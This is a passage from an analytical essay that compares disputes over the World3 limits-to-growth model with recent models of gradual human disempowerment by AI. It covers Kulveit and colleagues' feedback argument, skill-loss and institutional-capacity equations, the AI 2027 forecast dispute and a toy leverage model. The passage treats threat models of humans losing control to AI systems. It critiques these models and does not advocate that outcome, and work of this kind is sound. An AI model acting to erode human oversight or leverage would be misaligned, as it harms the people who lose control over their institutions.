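A turning point is a much better test than a stretch of growth, because an exponential curve or a straight line never turns. Some of World3's turning points were due by the time of Branderhorst's study. The next table uses her figures for rates of change to compare how the model and the real world changed over the last five years of data. A value of 1 means the model changed as fast as the data, and a negative value means it moved in the opposite direction.

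| | Standard run | Double resources | Comprehensive technology | Stabilized world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food per person | −1.30 | −1.13 | −0.62 | −0.73 |
| Death rate | −0.09 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Human welfare | −0.25 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.30 |

In all four scenarios, food per person was falling and the death rate had begun to rise. In the real world, food per person was rising and the death rate was falling. The levels still looked good, because a curve that has only just turned is not yet far from one that keeps going. (The food data ended in 2013, and Branderhorst compared them with the model's figures for 2015, which may exaggerate the difference.)

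In the 1972 standard run, industrial output per person peaks around 2015. In 2023 Nebel and colleagues found that industrial growth had slowed in recent years but saw no turning point. World population passed eight billion in 2022, about a billion more than the peak in the version of the standard run that Heath and colleagues rebuilt.

The modelers can fairly reply that they never claimed to know the dates. But if the dates are too uncertain to count against World3 when they pass without a collapse, nobody can use the model to warn that collapse is about to begin, as Turner came close to doing in 2014.

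Nebel and colleagues made the most specific recent forecast. In their recalibrated run, industrial output peaks at about the time they were writing, and resource depletion causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030. They cited several signs that the collapse might be starting. The Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, had been falling since 2019, and their education index since 2021. In 2020 the world's death rate had risen for the first time since 1964.

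A pandemic explains all of these at least as well as a resource shortage does, and the researchers acknowledge that World3 cannot reproduce such short events. Later figures favor the pandemic explanation. The United Nations reported in 2024 that life expectancy had returned to its earlier level in nearly all countries, and by 2023 the Human Development Index was above its 2019 value. In World3's collapse, by contrast, extraction takes more capital every year, so nothing in the model would cause a recovery within three years.

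Nebel and colleagues wrote that the timing of the forecast peak is unreliable because it depends on resources and pollution, the two sectors with the weakest data. They also consider the model's equations valid only while the curves are rising, because people would rearrange the economy in a collapse. On that view, the recalibrated model can show that growth is about to end but not what follows. Their forecast period runs until 2030, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. If industrial output per person is still rising after that, the recalibrated run will have failed, but this would not rule out the double-resource and technology scenarios, which turn down later.

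## What the dispute implies for models of AI-driven disempowerment

World3's most disputed curve links pollution to life expectancy, which demographers know how to measure. Since 2025, researchers have begun to model how much influence people would keep over their institutions if artificial intelligence (AI) did most of the work. This is harder to model because influence has no agreed unit and no statistical office recorded it in 1970.

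### The feedback argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any machine seizing power. People keep institutions serving their interests partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But institutions also depend on people, since companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to spread. The degree to which this dependence forces institutions to respond to people can be called human leverage. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

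Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. It works as a reinforcing loop:

1. AI does a job better or more cheaply than people, and competition pushes companies and governments to use it.
2. People earn less, so they have less to spend and pay a smaller share of taxes.
3. Institutions that depend less on people have less reason to respond to them.
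4. Companies and governments use this freedom to remove the remaining obstacles to automation, which leads back to the first step.

Wages have made up about 60 percent of American output for more than a century, so nobody has seen what happens when that share approaches zero. Kulveit and colleagues' nearest example is the rentier state, a country that lives mainly on oil revenue or similar income. Its government needs little tax from its citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

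Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the economy, culture or the state to keep the others in check can backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. They can then protect their interests only through politics, where AI is also weakening their influence.

The paper contains no equations, but it does propose things to measure, including AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether people can understand it. Statisticians could in principle collect the first two. But the argument depends on how these quantities affect institutions' responsiveness to people, and nobody knows how much less responsive a government becomes when wages fall from 60 to 30 percent of output. Kulveit and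 colleagues list the location of any tipping points as an open question. A year later, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) noted that even for military AI alone, gradual disempowerment still needed a formal framework to define it clearly.

The paper gives reasons for the direction of many effects, but its conclusion holds only if those effects are also large. The Sussex group's argument about missing data applies to it much as it did to World3.

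### Equations, numbers and data

Several papers have since put parts of the argument into equations. Nobody appears to have published a simulation of disempowerment that is both global and calibrated to data, so research on disempowerment has no close counterpart to World3 yet.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, come closest to calibration. They model how people lose skills that they hand over to AI. If *S* is skill on a scale from 0 to 1 and *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate, then

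yearly change in *S* = *α*(*S* + 0.01)(1 − *S*)(1 − *D*) − *βSD*.

The first part is learning, which requires practice and some existing skill, and the second is forgetting. Park and colleagues estimated *α* and *β* from 102 average mathematics scores in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. They could not estimate *α* precisely from the average of the developed countries, since values from 0.0001 to 0.1 fitted about equally well. Differences between countries narrowed the range to between 0.008 and 0.038. Better data therefore made *α* identifiable, which the recalibrations of World3 rarely achieved for that model's parameters.

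Park and colleagues' main result goes well beyond those data. In their simulations, average skill stays above 0.80 while AI is less than 80 percent as capable as human experts, but drops to 0.16 when AI reaches 90 percent. They put the threshold near 85 percent and estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 had passed it in 2023. The equations alone put the threshold at 100 percent, and the lower figure comes from a simulation of 100 people with random variation. They acknowledge that the evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the existence of a threshold. Mathematics scores are also a distant proxy for leverage, because a well-educated population can still have no say in how its country is run.

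Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models something closer to leverage, the capacity of human institutions to challenge decisions made by AI:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09).

Here *D* is the share of decisions that institutions delegate to AI, and the 0.09 applies only when institutions leave their capacity unused. Sahoo took the two rates from research on outsourcing, prison privatization, memory and similar subjects. *D* depends on the remaining capacity and on how strongly AI-run media amplify outrage, but the paper does not specify the curve for this relationship, so nobody can reproduce the runs from the printed equations.

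Sahoo's historical test uses the US federal budget, in which spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover with the economy. This may show that governments neglect prevention after a crisis, but it does not show that institutions lost the ability to do such work. It also does not show that AI would cause such a loss, because AI was not allocating the federal budget in those years.

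Two other models have equations but no data. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) links human thinking, the quality of available information and the capability of AI models trained on that information. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models one person's growing reliance on an AI adviser.

| Model | What it represents | Equations | Numbers | Data |
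|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Human skill and delegation | Complete | Partly estimated | Test scores; studies of skill loss in four fields |
| Sahoo | Institutions' capacity to challenge AI | One curve missing | Borrowed from other fields | One country's budget |
| Wu and colleagues | Human thinking, information, AI models | Complete | Illustrative | None |
| Oberman | One person's reliance on advice | Complete | Invented | None |

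Other papers each quantify a single aspect of disempowerment. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) uses equations to calculate human welfare under automation, with the main constants set to representative values. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) derives an index of how economic power passes from workers to AI, and calls the shift a "mathematical inevitability". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but only as conceptual shorthand. It leaves open how influence is distributed among people. Critics had objected to the same gap in World3, which treats the world as a single population.

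Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, measured signs of disempowerment in real chatbot conversations instead of running a simulation. They think people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI acting on its own. If such teams outcompete people who work without AI, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could begin to drift away from those values at that earlier stage. Their data concern individual users, so the effect of chatbot conversations on how states behave remains unmeasured.

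### The dispute over AI 2027

A dispute in 2025 showed how much a forecast can depend on the shape of one curve. In April of that year, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. The group also released a model of when AI would outperform the best programmers at AI companies. One version of the model extended a trend, measured by the research group METR, in how long people take to do the tasks that AI can complete.

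The forecasters divided most of their confidence between two curves, one in which task length doubles at regular intervals and one in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The table starts both curves at a task length of 15 minutes, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months, and leaves out the rest of the model.

| Task length | Doublings needed | Steady curve | Accelerating curve |
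|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 3 | 13.5 months | 12.2 months |
| 10 working years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The curves are hard to tell apart at first, but one takes twice as long as the other to reach ten working years. On the accelerating curve, the doubling times add up to 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, by which time task length is infinite.

A physicist who writes as titotal objected that many curves fit the same few data points, and that the forecasters had neither strong theoretical reasons nor enough evidence for choosing theirs. The forecasters answered in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025). They agreed that many curves can fit the data, admitted a bug in their code, and paid titotal and another critic $500 each. After the corrections, one forecaster's median date for the superhuman programmer moved from August 2027 to November 2029,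 and the probability of its arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30 percent.

They still defended the accelerating curve and thought they should have given it more than their original 45 percent weight. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has, by their definition, an infinite task length, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. This is a reason to expect acceleration at some point, but it does not show that acceleration has begun or that each doubling should take 10 percent less time.

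The forecasters' general defense was that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone", which is close to what Donella Meadows said about written and unspoken models. In *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought much of the disagreement was about how closely a model must match past data, and that titotal sometimes demanded too much. The forecasters conceded that they had not checked their time-horizon curves against past data before publication. With the bug fixed, the accelerating curve matched past data much better, and they attributed the improvement to luck.

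Task length is measured, so new data can eventually show which of the two curves fits better. A similar argument about human leverage could not be settled this way, because there is no comparable series of measurements.

### A small model of human leverage

A model with one stock is enough to show what the shape of a curve can do. Let *H* be human leverage, from 0 when institutions do not need people at all to 1 when they depend on people completely. Each year

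change in *H* = 0.10 × *f*(*H*) × (1 − *H*) − 0.05 × *H*.

The first term is the gain from institutions such as courts, unions and elections, which win back some of the leverage people have lost, (1 − *H*). The last term is the loss from automation, 5 percent of the remaining leverage a year. The curve *f* represents how strongly institutions protect leverage, from 0 to 1, and works like a table function in World3. All these numbers are invented.

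Suppose that protection is proportional to leverage, so *f*(*H*) = *H*. Leverage settles where the gain equals the loss:

0.10 × *H* × (1 − *H*) = 0.05 × *H*, so 1 − *H* = 0.5 and *H* = 0.5.

Now suppose that protection weakens faster than leverage does, so *f*(*H*) = *H*². The gain can match the loss only if

*H*(1 − *H*) = 0.5.

The left side peaks at 0.25, when *H* is 0.5. The loss is therefore greater at every level of leverage above zero, so leverage falls toward zero wherever it starts.

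Curves of the form *f*(*H*) = *H^p* include both cases. All give no protection when leverage is zero and full protection when it is 1. The results below are for a society that starts with high leverage.

| *p* | Protection when *H* = 0.5 | Long-run leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 1.3 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 |

The outcome switches near *p* = 1.29, where protection at the midpoint is about 0.41. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 in a quantity that nobody knows how to measure determines whether a society keeps a third of its leverage or loses all of it.

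### Which World3 arguments carry over

Forrester's rule that leaving a factor out means assuming it has no effect still holds, but the result depends on which factor is left out. Ignoring protection altogether sets *f* to 0, and leverage falls by 5 percent a year toward zero, whereas ignoring only the chance that protection might weaken sets *f* to 1, and leverage settles at two-thirds. Economic forecasters who never mention disempowerment usually make the second assumption, so Kulveit and colleagues can fairly ask for evidence that institutions will remain responsive.

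That does not justify any particular curve. A guess at World3's pollution multiplier was better than leaving pollution out if it was closer to the true value. In a model of disempowerment, a guess that is closer to the true value can still predict the wrong outcome. Suppose that the true curve is *H*² and leverage is now 0.8, so protection is 0.64. A modeler who assumes *f* = *H* puts protection at 0.80, which is much closer than the 0 assumed by a model without protection. Yet the modeler's version has leverage settling at 0.5, while the model without protection correctly has it falling to zero.

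Forrester's reply to Nordhaus, that a chart of real countries shows total rather than partial effects, applies here too. Suppose that protection is leverage (*H*) multiplied by the strength of the courts, and that in every country studied the courts are exactly as strong as leverage is high. A chart of these countries will show protection equal to *H*², which suggests that leverage will fall to zero. But the chart would be the same whether or not the courts will weaken as AI erodes leverage. If they weaken along with it, leverage does fall to zero, but if they stay at 0.8, protection is 0.8*H* and leverage settles at 0.375.

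Rentier states raise this problem because they differ from other countries in more than their source of revenue. The test scores raise it too, and Park and colleagues concede that such data cannot establish cause. Researchers can run experiments on individual skills, but they cannot randomly assign governments to live on AI profits. In one experiment that Park and colleagues cite, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17 percent lower than others on later exams without it, while students who received only hints showed no decline.

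Critics of World3 also complained that it left out the ways people adapt. Suppose that protection follows *H*², but people resist as they lose influence. They have more reason to resist the more they have lost, but need some leverage to succeed, so add a term to the curve:

*f*(*H*) = *H*² + *r* × *H* × (1 − *H*),

where *r* is the strength of the resistance. At *r* = 1 the formula simplifies to *f* = *H*, and leverage settles at 0.5. At 0.75 it settles at 0.41, and at 0.5 or below it still falls to zero. Moderate resistance only slows the loss, while strong resistance stops it.

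Kulveit and colleagues address adaptation by arguing that automation weakens the means people would use to respond, which amounts to arguing for a low *r*. But they give no way to tell whether *r* is 0.4 or 0.6. *The Human Utility Factor* leaves out a related response. Rising inequality could cause political instability that holds back automation, but the paper's constants cannot change to reflect this.

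*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for a different omission, the possibility that progress in AI will be interrupted. The leverage model represents uninterrupted progress as a constant loss rate of 5 percent. If the rate drops to 2 percent while leverage is still above 0.28, and protection follows *H*², leverage can recover to 0.72. For a society that starts at 0.9, the drop must come within about 41 years. If it comes later, leverage still falls to zero, but more slowly. As in World3, the timing of the response can matter as much as its strength.

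A model's good fit to the years before a turning point may be weak evidence that it is right about the years after. The table shows two runs that start at 0.9 and are updated once a year.

| Year | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = *H* | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| *f* = *H*² | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

After five years the runs differ by 0.01. Even if researchers could measure leverage to within 0.05, they could not tell the runs apart for the first 13 years. Park and colleagues face the same difficulty with their test scores. They fitted four curves to the seven average scores for the developed countries, and each accounted for 82 to 92 percent of the variation. Their own model fitted best. It is also the only one of the four in which skills barely return after people stop using AI, but the scores include no such period, so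 they cannot test that prediction.

### When no physical stock forces the outcome

The behavior-mode defense, that roughly correct numbers are enough, worked for World3's standard run because nothing refills the resource stock. No conservation law governs leverage, and people have won back political rights after losing them. In the leverage model, a slight change in the shape of one curve can move the final value from 0.5 to zero. A modeler of disempowerment therefore needs further argument to use the same defense.

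Sahoo makes a claim of this kind. In the model's runs, human capacity passes the point of no return after 40 to 50 years with slow rates of loss, 15 to 20 with middling rates, and 8 to 12 with fast rates. Because every run reaches the same endpoint, Sahoo treats the conclusion as robust. But the equation multiplies capacity each year by a number that is never above 1, so capacity can never rise. Like the TEMPO simulations that Keyfitz criticized, the runs agree because they share an equation. That equation also cannot produce the recovery that Sahoo reports for the most ambitious package of reforms. The mathematical "inevitability" in the paper on employment likewise depends on its equation being right.

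There is a serious case that irreversible steps could play the same role in models of disempowerment as the resource stock plays in World3. A government with automated police and soldiers no longer needs people who might refuse orders, and it can put down a revolt that would once have succeeded. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies and families to stop investing in skills that AI will soon replace. Once the people with those skills retire, few are left to teach them.

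In the leverage model, suppose each such step lowers a ceiling *M* on the leverage people can recover. The gain then depends on (*M* − *H*) instead of (1 − *H*). Let *M* start at 1 and fall by 2 percent a year. With *f* = *H*, leverage can hold steady only while *M* is above 0.5. *M* drops below that in year 35, and from then on leverage can only fall. Even if institutions always give full protection, leverage eventually follows two-thirds of *M*, so it shrinks toward zero as *M* does. The shape of *f* now affects only the timing of the decline, and the behavior-mode defense works again.

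The argument works only if the ceiling on human influence cannot rise. World3's assumption that its resource stock could only shrink was open to the same doubt. New laws or forms of organization might create new leverage, as trade unions once did. People have often regained lost influence, but always while the economy and the army still needed them. These examples therefore cannot show whether recovery would be possible without that need.

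Published models already differ on how lost skills recover. Park and colleagues multiply the rate of learning by existing skill, so a population that has forgotten nearly everything relearns very slowly. They write that irreversibility is "not assumed but emerges mathematically", but it follows from their decision to multiply, which is an assumption, as multiplication was in World3's life expectancy equation. In the model by Wu and colleagues, human capacity recovers at a rate that doesn't depend on how much remains.

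Suppose skill has fallen to 0.02 and people then stop using AI altogether. With a learning rate of 0.013 in both models, skill takes about 270 years to return to 0.5 under the equation that multiplies and 37 years under the one that does not. A loss that took 270 years to reverse would look irreversible to anyone alive at the time, while 37 years is about one working life. Researchers could begin to test which equation is more accurate by comparing how quickly people relearn a skill after losing a little of it and after losing most of it.

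### Reporting practices

AI now makes such models easier to build, so many more are likely to appear. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (2025) describes low-quality models as one of the greatest threats to wider adoption of system dynamics, and warns that automated model-building can skip the usual tests of confidence. The World3 dispute suggests some simple habits that would help readers judge the results.

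Modelers should label the evidence for each curve, and where possible for each point on it. World3's listing did not mark which table entries were definitions and which were guesses. In the leverage model, the meaning of 0 and 1 is a definition and everything else is invented. Park and colleagues did something similar to this labeling when they separated their measured rates of forgetting from their hypothetical threshold. Graphs of the results should also include the labels, so that readers can see which parts of a line depend on guesses.

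The shape of a curve can matter more than the constants, so varying only the constants is not enough. With *f* = *H*, changing both the 0.10 and the 0.05 by 10 percent in either direction keeps long-run leverage between 0.39 and 0.59. A modeler who tested only those changes would report a robust result and miss that raising *p* from 1 to 1.3 reduces leverage to zero. The million runs of World3 did not test the shapes of curves either. Modelers could test several curves that all fit the available evidence but differ in shape where there is none.

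Modelers should also run rival structures side by side. *Memetic Capture* (2026), for example, treats culture as the entry point for disempowerment, because culture is where people form the values by which they govern the economy and the state. Kulveit and colleagues treat culture, the economy and the state as each able to go wrong independently. A government that believed the first account might begin with recommendation algorithms, while one that believed the second would also have to protect wages and its own dependence on taxpayers. The government does not need to know which structure is right if a policy helps under both, but if the policy helps under only one, the modelers should say so before recommending it.

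Modelers should state in advance what observation would count against their model, and by when. Park and colleagues predict a sudden drop in skill as AI improves and a recovery much slower than the loss. If skills instead decline smoothly and return quickly, the structure of their model is wrong. To test the claim about leverage, researchers could choose countries where taxes on wages are shrinking as a share of revenue and track how often government policy follows public opinion. If that share fell by a third over ten years and policy followed opinion as closely as before, the link at the center of Kulveit and colleagues' argument would look weak, at least for losses of that size.

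The measure has to be unambiguous as well as early. Sahoo proposes counting how often officials challenge AI recommendations and treats a decline as a sign of lost capacity. But officials would also raise fewer challenges if the recommendations improved. To tell these two causes apart, researchers could plant known errors among the recommendations and count how many the officials catch.
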